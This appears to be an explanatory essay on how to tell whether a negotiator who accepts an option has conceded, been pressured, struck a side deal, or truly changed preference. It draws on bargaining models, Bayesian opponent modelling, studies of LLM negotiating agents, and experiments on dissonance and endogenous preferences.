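# Telling concessions from real changes of preference in group conversations

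## What it means to give in and what it means to change one's mind

When a group has to settle on one option, somebody usually accepts something other than what they first asked for. A negotiation scholar would call that a concession, a psychologist might suspect social pressure, and a philosopher might ask whether the person now wants something different. Each can be right about the same words in different meetings. A participant's *stated position* is what they tell the group they want or accept. Their *private preference* is how they would rank the options if nobody else could see or punish the answer. The stated position can change while the private preference stays the same, in committees, in peace talks, and now also in conversations where AI systems negotiate, mediate or write the minutes.

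In an invented example, some colleagues must choose whether to launch a product in March, June or September, while an AI note-taker turns their conversation into minutes. One of them, Dev, values September at 100, June at 60 and March at 20, where a higher number means he wants the option more. He argues for September, but most of the others want June. If they cannot agree, the launch is cancelled and Dev's team moves to a different project. After a long meeting he says, "All right, June."

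### When saying yes makes sense

Dev has reason to accept June if

u(June) + s ≥ d − P.

Here u(June) is how much Dev values a June launch by itself, and s is how much he values a *side deal*, a benefit on another matter given in return for his support on this one. With no side deal, s is zero. His *reservation value*, d, is how much he values ending without an agreement, in this case the value to him of the other project. P is how unpleasant holding out would be for him: the boss's displeasure, his colleagues' irritation, and two more hours in the room. The left side is what he gets by saying yes, and the right side is what he gets by saying no.

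This is close to the textbook rule. The Program on Negotiation's *reservation point* entry describes the threshold as the point of indifference between taking a deal and pursuing one's best alternative. In *BATNAs in Negotiation*, Sebenius (2017) complains that people read "alternative" too narrowly, as an outside option that has nothing to do with the other side. (BATNA stands for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".) Spouses, business partners, or a union and the shippers it bargains with will most likely still be dealing with each other after a "no". What follows the "no" can therefore include new costs and risks, lost benefits and a damaged relationship, and an acceptable deal must be worth at least as much as all of that combined. Colleagues are plainly in this position. Sebenius's accounting combines d and P into one number, which is all a negotiator needs to decide whether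 to sign. Working out what the signature shows about Dev requires separating them again.

Under the condition, Dev compares June only with reaching no agreement, so he can accept June and still prefer September. Meeting the condition doesn't oblige him to accept June. If he thought the others were about to give in, he might meet it comfortably and still hold out.

### Four stories behind one sentence

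| Story | June | September | s | d | P | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | 60 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 ≥ 40 |
| Preference change | 90 | 50 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 90 ≥ 70 |
| Agreement under pressure | 60 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 60 ≥ 40 |
| Side deal | 60 | 100 | 25 | 70 | 0 | 85 ≥ 70 |

Suppose first that the other project is dull, worth 40 to Dev. June, worth 60 to him, beats it, but March, worth 20, would not. He makes a *concession* by agreeing to June, because he accepts an option that he still ranks lower in order to avoid having no agreement. Bellamy, Kornprobst and Reh (2012), in *Introduction: Meeting in the Middle*, distinguish compromise from consensus and characterize compromise by concessions, the absence of coercion, and continued controversy. Controversy continues here because Dev still thinks September is the better month.

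Now make the other project attractive, worth 70. June at 60 is no longer enough, and something has to supply the missing 10 points.

New information might change Dev's mind. Suppose a colleague reports halfway through the meeting that a rival will launch in August. Dev now thinks a September launch would be late, so he lowers its score to 50 and raises the score for June, which is ahead of the rival's launch, to 90. This is a *preference change*, a change in the private ranking itself.

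Alternatively, the news never comes and Dev's ranking does not change, but the department head has made it clear that she will remember who blocked June. That penalty lowers the value of refusing by 30, from 70 to 40, and he gives in. *Agreement under pressure* is acceptance that a person would not have given if refusing carried no social, hierarchical or physical penalty. The test is whether the person would still agree if P were zero. Dev would still agree in the concession story, even if the head had glowered all afternoon, so the presence of pressure alone does not make an agreement a pressured one.

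In the last story, a colleague promises to support Dev's request for two more engineers if he supports June. The promise is worth 25 to Dev, which raises the value of supporting June to 85, above the 70 for the alternative. Politicians often make such deals, known as side-payments. Warren, Mansbridge and colleagues count them among the practices that make political negotiation more effective, but add that they may also violate democratic principles.

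*Compliance* means agreeing in public while the private preference stays the same. Taken literally, this definition covers every story here except the one with the rival. The psychologist Herbert Kelman uses the word more narrowly in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006), where a person complies when they accept influence to get a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. His definition fits the side deal and the pressured yes but not the plain concession, because Dev isn't seeking a particular reaction from anyone. Kelman contrasts compliance with internalization, in which a person accepts influence because it fits their own values.

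In real meetings, people agree for a mix of these reasons. If the favour (s) and the pressure (P) were each worth 6, with d at 70, Dev would accept (66 against 64), but he would refuse if either were removed. His yes would then be both a side deal and an agreement under pressure, and arguing over which it "really" was would be pointless.

### New ends and new beliefs about means

The rival's launch changes Dev's ranking of months, but it need not change anything he cares about more deeply. Perhaps all he ever wanted was good sales, and September was a means to that. Let q be the probability that he gives to an August launch by the rival. If he values September at 100 without the rival and 50 with it, and June at 60 and 90 respectively, then

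u(September) = 100 − 50q and u(June) = 60 + 30q.

The two lines cross at q = 1/2, and above that Dev ranks June first. But June passes his reservation value of 70 at q = 1/3. If he half-believes the rumour, say at q = 0.4, September is worth 80 to him and June 72, so he will accept June while still ranking September higher. He has then both changed his mind and conceded, because the rumour raised his estimate of June enough to make it acceptable but not enough to make it his first choice.

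Dev's ends, by contrast, would change if a colleague described what the last September launch did to the support staff's summer and he came to care about their holidays for their own sake. Information prompts this change too, so the fact that Dev learned something does not settle which kind of change took place. A better check is to imagine withdrawing the information. If the August launch turns out to be gossip, Dev should go straight back to favoring September if he cares only about sales. If the story about the support staff turns out to be exaggerated, he may still care about their summers.

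### A poor alternative or a penalty

Dev's threshold is 40 both when he concedes and when he agrees under pressure. He would accept June and refuse March in either case, so we can't tell the two apart from his choices among the three months. They differ in why the threshold is 40. When he concedes, his alternative to agreeing is poor, and it would be just as poor if nobody minded his refusing. Under pressure, he has a good alternative, but other people would penalize him for taking it.

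That line can blur, because people can also tamper with d. Sebenius tells negotiators to consider whether to worsen the other side's alternative. If the department head cancels the attractive project a week before the meeting to deprive Dev of that alternative, d is formally 40 and his yes looks like a concession. In the encyclopedia article *Coercion*, Kiener reports David Zimmerman's view that even an offer can coerce if the person who makes it is actively keeping the other from something better, such as an employer who offers badly paid work while blocking every other job. By that reasoning, the 30 points Dev lost belong in P.

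Side deals can also be hard to distinguish from threats. The acceptance condition can be rearranged as u(June) + s + P ≥ d, so 30 points of reward affect acceptance exactly as much as 30 points of penalty. Suppose the head usually gives the weekend shifts to whoever last annoyed her, and promises to spare Dev if he backs June. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article started the modern debate, held that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than a baseline, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off. The baseline can be what normally happens or what morally ought to happen. Kiener retells Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and proposes to skip a beating in return for some task. This is an offer compared with the usual morning, but a threat compared with how the slave ought to be treated. Nozick let the recipient's own preference between the two baselines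 decide, which makes the proposal a threat. His rule would make the head's promise a threat too, though critics dispute it.

*Coerced agreement* is agreement under pressure where other participants impose the penalty for refusing. Some theorists would narrow this definition by requiring that the imposing be wrongful, so that "do your job or I will fire you" would not count as coercion. Others count even a police officer's legitimate "drop the gun" as coercion. The broad definition lets an observer classify a conversation without first deciding who was in the right. Kiener notes that its defenders often admit it does not by itself settle when consent is void, so Dev's coerced yes may still bind him.

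### Tiredness

Refusing can have a cost that nobody imposes. Suppose that Dev slept badly and that his 30 consists only of the prospect of two more hours at the table. He gives in, though he would not have done so if he were rested. He has agreed under pressure, but the pressure comes only from his circumstances, and according to Kiener, almost all theorists think that coercion requires a person or a group. If a chair sees Dev flagging and keeps the meeting going until he stops objecting, however, the chair is imposing the cost.

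Most evidence on how fatigue affects people's statements comes from police work. Krizan and Curran (2024), in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, describe two routes from exhaustion to a false confession. A tired suspect may comply superficially to get out of the room, or lost sleep may weaken memory and reasoning so much that a suspect faced with invented evidence comes to believe they are guilty. For Dev, the first would be a larger P. The second is worse, because it distorts the numbers he is comparing. In the experimental work they cite, sleep-deprived participants were about five times more likely to sign a false confession, though they call this evidence preliminary and say that nobody has yet established how extreme the fatigue must be. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* cites an analysis of 125 proven false confessions, of which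 84% followed interrogations of more than six hours. A sample made up only of false confessions cannot show how often long questioning produces one, and a planning meeting is not an interrogation. Still, the direction of the effect is hard to doubt. The US Supreme Court has held that 36 hours of continuous interrogation is coercive in itself, though in that case someone was controlling how long the questioning lasted.

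### Why the difference matters

Agreement given under pressure may not last. In a 1958 experiment, Kelman played Black college freshmen a taped interview about the Supreme Court's ruling on school segregation. The speaker was presented as powerful (able to give or withhold things the students needed), attractive, credible, or none of these. The students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires, under different conditions. Those who heard the powerful speaker showed a changed opinion only under that speaker's surveillance, while those who heard the credible speaker showed it regardless. The experiment used a single taped message and involved no bargaining, so it differs from Dev's meeting, but Kelman later applied the same idea to peacemaking. He argued that threats and bribes tend to produce only compliance, and that a settlement based on power and the public's weariness of conflict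 needs continued monitoring. He still saw value in such settlements, because they can stop a destructive conflict and prepare the way for something better.

Dev's agreement would also end under different conditions in each story. If he conceded, it lasts until his alternative is worth more than 60. If he made a side deal, it lasts as long as the promised help is worth at least 10 to him. If he was pressured, it lasts as long as refusing would leave him at least 10 worse off, so the launch date may change if the department head leaves in April. If his preference changed, it lasts as long as he believes in the rival.

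We can use the same numbers to gauge resentment by comparing what Dev gets with what he would have had if he could have walked away freely. The concession and the preference change each leave him 20 points better off, and the side deal leaves him 15 points better off. Only the pressured agreement leaves him worse off, with 60 points instead of 70.

Other people may later misread Dev's agreement. Someone planning another launch next year might look up the minutes, see that the team agreed on June, perhaps because an AI note-taker recorded it as a consensus, and conclude that Dev likes June launches. But in three of the four stories he still puts September 40 points ahead, and in the pressured one he would rather have had no agreement at all.

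There are four competing views on how to read a sentence like Dev's. The first is that people's wants stay fixed and every shift in position is a bargaining move. The second is that conversation itself changes what people want. The third, which draws on conformity experiments and research on preference falsification (misstating one's wishes under social pressure), is that public agreement can hide an unchanged private preference. The fourth comes from thinking about coalitions (participants who coordinate their positions or actions to get an outcome), and under it an agreement would be judged by what the partners do next.

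## The view that wants stay fixed and every shift is a bargaining move

Bargaining theory usually gives each party a fixed ranking of the possible deals and a reservation value, and treats everything that changes during the talks as tactics. If Dev argues for September at two o'clock and accepts June at four, a bargaining theorist would say that he valued September at 100 and June at 60 throughout, and accepted June because he had given up on getting September.

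There are good reasons to hold this view. A negotiator who opens with the least he would accept will probably get no more than that, so it makes sense for people with stable wants to ask for too much at first and then come down. What Dev needs from a launch date, such as time to finish testing, rarely changes in two hours. The view also yields a firm prediction. If Dev's ranking is fixed, he will take September over June whenever he can choose freely, whatever he said in the meeting. An observer who assumes Dev's wants can change with each remark can explain any series of remarks, and so can't predict the next one.

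In automated negotiation, the assumption that wants stay fixed is true by design. Engineers specify in advance what each software agent values, and the negotiation doesn't change it. Much of the mathematics of concession comes from this field.

### Concession curves

A negotiator with fixed wants still has to decide how much to ask for at each moment. The usual answer is a target utility that starts high and falls to the reservation value as the deadline nears. Plotted against time, the target makes a *concession curve*. A standard formula comes from Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998), who designed agents to bargain over prices and deadlines inside firms such as British Telecom. They apply it directly to prices and other terms. Rewritten for utility, and for a negotiator who opens by asking for everything, it is

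u′(t) = u_max − (u_max − d) · (t/T)^(1/β)

Here u′(t) is the target at time t, u_max is the value of the best possible deal, d is the reservation value, T is the deadline, and β sets the shape of the curve. When β is 1, the target falls by the same amount every minute. When β is below 1, the target hardly changes until the deadline is close and then drops, which negotiation researchers call a Boulware tactic. When β is above 1, the target drops early, and the negotiator is called a "conceder".

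Suppose Dev starts at 100, his reservation value is 40 and the meeting lasts two hours. June becomes acceptable once his target falls to 60, which happens at t = T · (2/3)^β. He accepts June after 16 minutes if β = 5, after 80 if β = 1, and after 111 if β = 0.2. His wants are the same in all three cases, but an observer might wrongly think that somebody had persuaded the quick Dev and worn down the slow one.

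Faratin and colleagues' agents accept an offer when it is worth more to them than the counter-offer they were about to send. That counter-offer can change with time, so an agent can refuse a deal now and accept it an hour later without receiving any new argument. An agent can also concede faster because few other suppliers are left, or copy the size of the other side's last concession, and it can blend these tactics in changing proportions.

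A curve with one exponent has only one bend, and some people hold firm, give ground in the middle and then hold firm again. To capture this, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, fit an S-shaped curve to each side's offers, y(x) = m + b · tanh(ax − c). In this formula x is the turn number, m the middle of the range of offers, b half the total movement, a the pace and c the timing of the steepest part. (They print the labels "conceder" and "Boulware" the wrong way round when they describe the older formula.)

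### Working back from offers to wants

If people's wants stay fixed and only their tactics change, an observer who knows roughly how people concede can infer what they want from their offers. This running estimate of another party's preferences is called an *opponent model*. *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) describes an influential method for building one.

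The observer first lists candidate preference profiles. Each profile h scores an offer b by adding up the issues:

U(b | h) = Σ wᵢ · eᵢ(xᵢ)

The weight wᵢ is how much issue i matters, and eᵢ(xᵢ) is how good the proposed option is on that issue, from 0 to 1. To keep the list manageable, Hindriks and Tykhonov consider only rankings of the issues and turn each ranking into weights by a fixed rule. With five issues, the weights are 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15. Option values can rise steadily along the range, fall steadily, or peak within it.

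Next comes an assumption about tactics. The other party's target is taken to be u′(t) = 1 − 0.05t, where t counts the rounds, so that it starts at the maximum and loses a twentieth each round. The observer can then ask how likely an offer would be under each profile:

P(b | h) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(U(b | h) − u′(t))² / 2σ²)

A profile gets a high likelihood if the offer would be worth about the target amount to someone with that profile. The spread σ represents how unsure the observer is about the pace of concession. Bayes' rule then multiplies each profile's previous probability by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1.

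Suppose a job candidate is bargaining over salary and holidays. In round 6, when the assumed target is 0.7, she asks for the full salary and gives up all the holidays. If salary ranks first for her, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3 and her offer is worth 0.67, close to the target, but if holidays rank first, it is worth only 0.33. If the two rankings were equally likely beforehand and σ is 0.2, the probability that salary ranks first is now 84%. The method assumes that people first give up what matters least to them. Her opening bid would have given no information about the weights, because asking for the best of everything scores 1 whatever they are.

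Estimating the other side's preferences can lead to better deals. When several offers are equally good for itself, Hindriks and Tykhonov's agent picks the one the other side would probably like most. In a test with four issues, a dealer that learned in this way scored 0.83 and the buyer scored 0.76. When the dealer considered only its own utility, it scored 0.64 and the buyer scored 0.56. These results show that the estimates were useful, but Hindriks and Tykhonov left it to later work to check the learned profiles against the true ones.

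### Adding what people say

Offers are few, and people also talk. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, keep the Bayesian machinery and add evidence from speech. A language model reads each remark and turns it into a signal with a target (an issue, an option or a comparison) and a stance (prefer or oppose). If a party voices a preference for issue x, the likelihood of that signal z under profile h is

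P(z | h) = w_x / Σ wₘ

so a profile in which x carries more weight gains probability. The update then combines the offer and the remark:

P(h | offer, z) ∝ P(offer | h) · P(z | h) · P(h)

They tested it on a game from *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), which adapts a classroom negotiation exercise for language models. Six parties must settle five issues about a harbour sports park: where to build it, how much to protect the ecology, hiring rules, federal funding, and compensation for neighbouring cities. Each party has a secret score for every option, up to 100 points in total, and a secret minimum. The developer, SportCo, opens. The parties then take turns over 24 rounds to propose deals and explain them publicly, and SportCo makes the final proposal. That proposal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including SportCo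 and the Department of Tourism, which both hold vetoes.

Konishi and colleagues chose a hard version of the game, in which 21 of the 720 possible deals satisfy five parties including both veto holders, and 3 satisfy all six. Abdelnabi and colleagues' basic game has about 55 passable deals. One deal that satisfies everybody has an amphibious site, balanced ecological protection, union priority in hiring, $2 billion of federal funding and $300 million of compensation.

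| Party | Most valuable issue | Minimum | Score for this deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SportCo | Funding | 53 | 54 |
| Department of Tourism | Funding | 70 | 72 |
| Environmental League | Ecology | 45 | 47 |
| Labour Union | Hiring rules | 50 | 88 |
| Other Cities | Compensation | 50 | 54 |
| Mayor | Funding | 55 | 74 |

The League could score 100 with a land-based site and maximum protection, so it gives up 53 points by accepting this deal. It can't have changed its mind, because its score sheet never changes. Bullying it into saying yes wouldn't affect the result either, because the last proposal passes or fails based on the score sheets, without a vote.

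Konishi and colleagues ran each method 500 times with GPT-4.1 playing all six parties. The table gives the share of games that ended in a deal acceptable to all six, and the share that ended in a deal acceptable to at least five, including the veto holders. In the last three rows, every party estimates the others' preferences.

| Method | All six | At least five |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit modelling | 0.37 | 0.76 |
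| Bayesian, offers only | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Bayesian, offers and speech | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Language model guesses the scores directly | 0.32 | 0.69 |

Modelling raised full agreement from 0.37 to 0.62, but offers alone accounted for 19 of those 25 points. Speech added the other six and slightly reduced the five-party rate. When only SportCo did the modelling, speech made almost no difference (0.46 against 0.45).

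SportCo's estimates were rough. Their average squared error was 159 with offers and speech, 189 with offers only and 163 when the language model guessed directly. An error of 159 means a typical miss of nearly 13 points on options worth between 0 and 60. The League's preferences were especially hard to estimate from offers alone, with an error of 324 that fell to 201 when speech was added. This may be partly because the League cares about only two issues, while the ranking rule never gives the top two more than 60% of the weight. The direct guesses were almost as accurate on average as the full method, but they led to fewer full agreements than no explicit modelling. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method did better because its errors were more evenly spread across the parties.

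Konishi and colleagues also assume that people broadly mean what they say, which is a large assumption in a negotiation, where a party can gain by calling a trivial issue vital and then "giving it up" for something in return. A false remark could badly distort the estimate of a party's preferences. Under the ranking rule, one remark in favour of an issue is five times as likely from a party that ranks it first as from a party that ranks it last. By contrast, with σ set to 1.0, as in their work, a single offer can shift the odds between two profiles by a factor of at most about 1.6 if utilities run from 0 to 1. They propose a reliability score that would reduce the influence of remarks that don't fit the offers, but a tracker that reads only speech couldn't compare the two.

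The instructions to their language model include a sensible warning that a party may have proposed an option as a compromise while preferring another. They also require at least one signal for every participant, so the method assigns a preference even to someone who has revealed nothing. The method also doesn't estimate reservation values, which are what distinguish Dev's plain concession from his pressured one.

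### Two offers with two explanations

All of these estimates assume that the weights stay fixed. A supplier bargaining over price and delivery time might first ask for everything it wants on price and nothing on delivery, then in the next round ask for everything it wants on delivery and nothing on price.

If price has a weight of 0.7 and delivery 0.3 throughout, the first proposal was worth 0.7 to the supplier and the second is worth 0.3, so the supplier has made a large concession. But if the supplier's best machine broke down between the two proposals and the weights swapped, the second proposal is also worth 0.7, so the supplier has conceded nothing.

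The Bayesian formula can compare these explanations, but the result depends on the assumed concession curve. We give them even prior odds and set σ to 0.2.

| Assumed target in the two rounds | Concession, weights fixed | No concession, weights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, then 0.65 (slow) | 18% | 82% |
| 0.70, then 0.30 (fast) | 88% | 12% |

After watching the same two proposals, an observer who expects slow concessions concludes that the supplier's priorities changed, while one who expects fast concessions concludes that it gave in.

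More proposals of the same kind may not help, because if the supplier now trims its delivery demand, it could be continuing a concession from 0.3 or beginning one from 0.7. The buyer learns more by making the supplier choose between the issues, most simply by offering back the first proposal. If the supplier's weights are fixed, that deal is worth 0.7 to it, more than the 0.3 it was just asking for, so it should accept at once. If the weights have swapped, the deal is worth only 0.3 and its latest request 0.7, so it should refuse.

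Smaller trades can also distinguish fixed weights from swapped ones. With fixed weights, the supplier would rather get anything over 3/7 of its price demand than all of its delivery demand, because 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3. With swapped weights, even its whole price demand would be worth less to it than its delivery demand. The buyer could therefore ask how much movement on price the supplier would want in return for dropping delivery altogether. "About half" would suggest fixed weights, and "no amount" would suggest swapped ones. The supplier might exaggerate. It has more to lose by turning down a real offer than by giving a misleading answer, though a stubborn supplier may still refuse in the hope of something better.

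Even if the supplier refuses the trade, it may have cared most about delivery all along and opened with a bluff about price. To rule that out, the buyer would need to have offered the same trade both before and after the supposed change.

### A better alternative halfway through

People can also shift their positions because the value of walking away has changed. Urmi and Baten (2026) studied this in *Strategic Adaptation Under Contextual Change*. Fifty pairs of people, one playing an HR representative and the other a job candidate, negotiated by chat for six rounds over salary, bonus, stock options and holidays. Each would get 35 points if they reached no deal. After the third round, one randomly chosen person in each pair learned that this outside option had risen to 50, but the other wasn't told.

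The points for each salary or number of holidays stayed the same when the alternative changed. The package in the middle of every range is $100,000, a 10% bonus, $10,000 in stock and 20 days off. It gives the candidate 42 points and the HR representative 37, so both should prefer it to the original alternative. If the candidate's alternative rises to 50 points, the package is no longer good enough. The representative sees the candidate suddenly reject a reasonable deal and may conclude that he has become greedy about salary. An opponent model that assumes a steadily falling target could make a similar mistake. It can't represent a rising target, so it may fit the wrong weights to the tougher demands.

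After the change, the share of positional, self-advantaging behaviour rose by about 10 percentage points, neutral behaviour fell by 15, and people switched less often between cooperative and positional tactics. The new alternative may not explain all of this, because every pair experienced the change, so there was no comparison group whose alternatives stayed the same, and the second half of any negotiation is also closer to the deadline. The averages also include the people who weren't told. The experiment is better evidence that behaviour can shift while the payoffs for every issue stay fixed than of how much of the shift the new alternative caused.

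### How AI bargainers concede

AI agents ought to be the easiest case for the fixed-wants view, because experimenters can assign their preferences. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) describes negotiations over a car in which the language model Qwen3-235B played both buyer and seller. The two sides had ten terms to settle, and each had its own private set of weights for them. In some negotiations, the experimenters gave one side a ranked summary of what the other cared about. In their written reasoning, the informed agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation.

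The agents made poor use of the information. When only the seller had it, the seller's average score fell by 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the buyer's rose by 0.069. The seller's fall is less than twice its standard error and could be chance, but there was no sign of an advantage. Turn by turn, agents moved towards what they thought the other side wanted without gaining on their own priorities. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't. The final price followed the first price mentioned much more closely than it did either side's weights. Requiring the agents to write down what they would give and what they wanted in return didn't make the deals more efficient.

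Shah and colleagues found that four small OpenAI models made odd concessions when bargaining over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, but two of the models settled at $225,000. Changing the prompts to give one side a better alternative or less time pressure had little consistent effect, and one model conceded fastest as a buyer in a strong position. However, the buyer prompts for these power tests give $225,000 as the target price, so a buyer model that opens there may simply be following its instructions.

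Shah and colleagues also concluded that better models don't negotiate better, but newer evidence contradicts this. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain over a price with a simulated opponent that conceded according to a rule the researchers had written. Where a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the available gain and GPT-5.5 captured 61%. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models in the house study, captured 19%, less than the 39% captured by a simple script that gave up 30% of its remaining room with each offer.

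Even so, the stronger models' estimates of their opponent didn't improve over ten rounds. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct Bayesian estimate in every round closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of the best possible strategy. All 13 models did worse when the opponent's language gave real clues to its stance, partly because friendly wording led them to concede too much.

The agents' wants are fixed in all these experiments, but many of the shifts are poor bargaining moves or hardly bargaining moves at all. When a seller agent gives away the premium interior for nothing, its utilities haven't changed and it isn't following a clever plan. An opponent model that assumes sensible concessions would infer that the seller never valued the interior.

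### Does the method assume its own answer?

The main objection to this view is that its methods assume wants stay fixed, which is the point in question. Every profile on Hindriks and Tykhonov's list stays the same from the first offer to the last. A supplier whose weights swap isn't on the list, so its starting probability is zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise it however many offers come in. The method will classify a real change of mind as a concession, as noise, or as some other set of fixed weights. This matters because there is evidence that negotiating can change how people value the options.

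The reply is that nobody can infer anything from offers without some assumption of this kind, because an observer who allows any weights and any target in every round can explain any series of offers in countless ways. Hindriks and Tykhonov admit that steady concession "may not always be realistic", but they defend the assumption by arguing that parties usually have to make some concessions to reach a deal.

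Some assumption is necessary, as the reply says, but it doesn't have to be this one. An observer can add profiles whose weights change and decide in advance how likely such changes are. Under the slow curve, the supplier's swapped weights end up the likelier explanation if the observer initially gave them more than an 18% chance. Under the fast curve, the threshold is 88%. Stating these thresholds shows how much of the conclusion came from the offers and how much from the observer's starting assumption.

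How much a wrong assumption matters depends on what the observer needs to know. A buyer who only wants to close the deal can accept the supplier's second proposal without knowing why it changed. Someone recording what the supplier wants needs to know whether the supplier made a concession or changed its preferences, because they would list price first in one case and delivery first in the other.

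## The view that conversation changes what people want

Many political theorists who favour public deliberation, and some researchers who study negotiation, think that people's priorities often change during a conversation, because people work out part of what they want while they talk. On this view, when Dev gives up September and accepts June, he may now prefer June.

The view is most plausible when people start without a settled ranking of the options. Dev may know that he wants enough time for testing and no embarrassment on launch day without ever having asked himself whether June is better than March. Before the group discusses it, he has no private ranking of the two months to reveal or conceal. He forms one as he answers his colleagues' questions, and it may depend on which questions they ask.

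Some negotiation records are consistent with this view. A support system called Inspire asks people for their preferences before they negotiate, and afterwards looks for changes to the deal that would help one side without hurting the other. *Preferences in Negotiations* (Gimpel 2007) cites an analysis in which 58% of the agreements left room for such an improvement, but only 23% of the negotiators who had reached these agreements would accept it. Most of them turned down a change that, by their original preferences, would not have hurt them. Their preferences may have changed by then. But the system may also have measured their preferences badly at the start, or they may have been unwilling to reopen a finished deal and admit that they could have done better.

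### Four ways a ranking can change

New facts, such as the news of the rival's launch, are the simplest cause of change. Someone who thinks wants are fixed can easily accept this, because only Dev's beliefs about how to reach a goal have changed.

An argument can have the same effect using only facts Dev already knows. A colleague might point out that half the testers take their holidays in August. Dev knew this but had never connected it with his plan to test in August. September now looks less attractive to him.

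Conversation can also produce a new option. If somebody proposes releasing the product to existing customers in June and to everyone else in September, Dev might value that plan at 110, more than the 100 he gave to September, and accept at once. His acceptance isn't a concession, since he likes the plan better than what he asked for. His ranking of the three original months hasn't changed either.

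Concern for another participant has a deeper effect, because it can change what Dev wants for its own sake. For example, he might come to care about the support staff's summer. Someone who thinks wants are fixed could reply that Dev always wanted to treat people decently and has only learned how. But that want is so general that it would be consistent with almost anything he did next.

Finally, people may come to like an option because they have accepted it. A week after agreeing to June, Dev thinks it is a good month, though he has heard no new information or arguments and feels no new sympathy for anyone. This route matters most for telling concessions from changes of preference, because it can begin with a concession.

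### The student-loan negotiation

Curhan, Neale and Ross (2004) looked for such changes during a negotiation. In their experiment, *Dynamic Valuation*, one person in each pair played a student and the other a financial aid officer, and the pair had to settle three terms of a student loan. As Gimpel describes the procedure, both people wrote down an offer at the same time in each round. Each then rated how desirable every possible agreement was, including the ones nobody had proposed. After that they had two and a half minutes to argue and explain. They reached a deal when both wrote down the same offer in the same round.

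The participants rated the whole set of contracts repeatedly, so the researchers could compare each contract's ratings before and after somebody proposed it. People came to like the proposals they had made themselves, especially a contract that became the final agreement. Curhan and colleagues had predicted this from the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict, and try to reduce it. Someone who has just proposed a contract can reduce the discomfort by deciding that it is a good one.

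The experiment also tested a prediction from *reactance* theory, which concerns how people respond when they feel that others are restricting their freedom. The theory suggests that negotiators will think less of a proposal because it came from the other side. The loan officers did rate the proposals they received lower, but the students didn't. Because the effect appeared in only one role, the experiment gives only weak support for a general rule. Where both effects occur, though, the parties' preferences move apart, because each side comes to like its own offers more and the other side's less, even while the offers themselves may be getting closer.

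Curhan and colleagues also varied what happened before the first offers. Some participants rated the proposals in advance, and some had a brief discussion with their counterpart. Both changes altered the effects on liking, how often pairs reached agreement, and how satisfied people were afterwards. This is hard to explain if people's wants are fixed, because a few minutes of rating or talking shouldn't change how much someone later values a loan contract with the same terms.

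The experiment leaves some doubt about what caused what. The participants chose their own offers, so a student who was already starting to prefer a longer repayment period would have been more likely to propose it. In that case, the change in preference would have led to the proposal. The talk between rounds could also have given students ordinary reasons to change their minds.

### A balcony in every offer

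In *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, Gimpel avoided the first of these problems by controlling the offers. In April 2005, students in Karlsruhe negotiated online with a software landlord over a flat's rent, lift and balcony. Gimpel randomly assigned each student to one of four landlords: one always offered a lift, one never offered a lift, one always offered a balcony and one never offered a balcony. The landlord's other terms varied at random, with a slight tendency to become more generous.

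After the bargaining ended, a second landlord offered everyone the same contract. The students said how much lower the rent would have to be for them to accept a flat without the lift, or without the balcony. If the bargaining had not changed their preferences, the average answers should have been about the same in every group.

| First landlord's offers | Students | Rent cut to lose the lift | Rent cut to lose the balcony |
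|---|---|---|---|
| Always a lift | 13 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Never a lift | 14 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Always a balcony | 7 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Never a balcony | 8 | 15.2 | 3.9 |

Students who had seen a lift in every offer wanted more than twice as much to give it up as students who had never seen one. For the balcony, they wanted eight times as much. Both differences were statistically significant, but the differences for the feature that the landlord hadn't controlled were not. Gimpel attributes this to people starting to feel they own what the other side keeps offering, so that giving it up feels like a loss. He thinks this attachment could also explain the results of Curhan and colleagues.

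The groups were small and the answers were noisy. The two balcony groups differed by 13 points even on the lift, which the offers should not have affected. The students' answers also had no effect on the single €50 prize. And a landlord who always includes a balcony may lead people to believe that most flats have one, without making them more attached to balconies. Still, the random assignment makes it likely that the offers caused the difference. An opponent model would probably be wrong about these students, since someone who becomes reluctant to give up a balcony late in the bargaining looks like someone who cared about balconies from the start.

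### How a concession can become a preference

The best-known experiment on how people come to agree with their own words did not involve bargaining. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, gave male students at Stanford an hour of deliberately dull work. The students spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off again, then half an hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then said that his usual assistant was away, and paid some students one dollar and others twenty to tell the next participant, a young woman who in fact worked for the researchers, that the tasks were enjoyable. A control group did the tasks but told nobody that they were fun.

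Afterwards an interviewer asked each student how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The students had little reason to keep up the lie, because they believed the psychology department was running the interviews to improve its experiments, and the interviewer didn't know what each student had received.

The control group rated the tasks −0.45 on average. Students paid twenty dollars rated them −0.05, which was hardly different, but students paid one dollar rated them +1.35, so the smaller payment produced the larger change of opinion.

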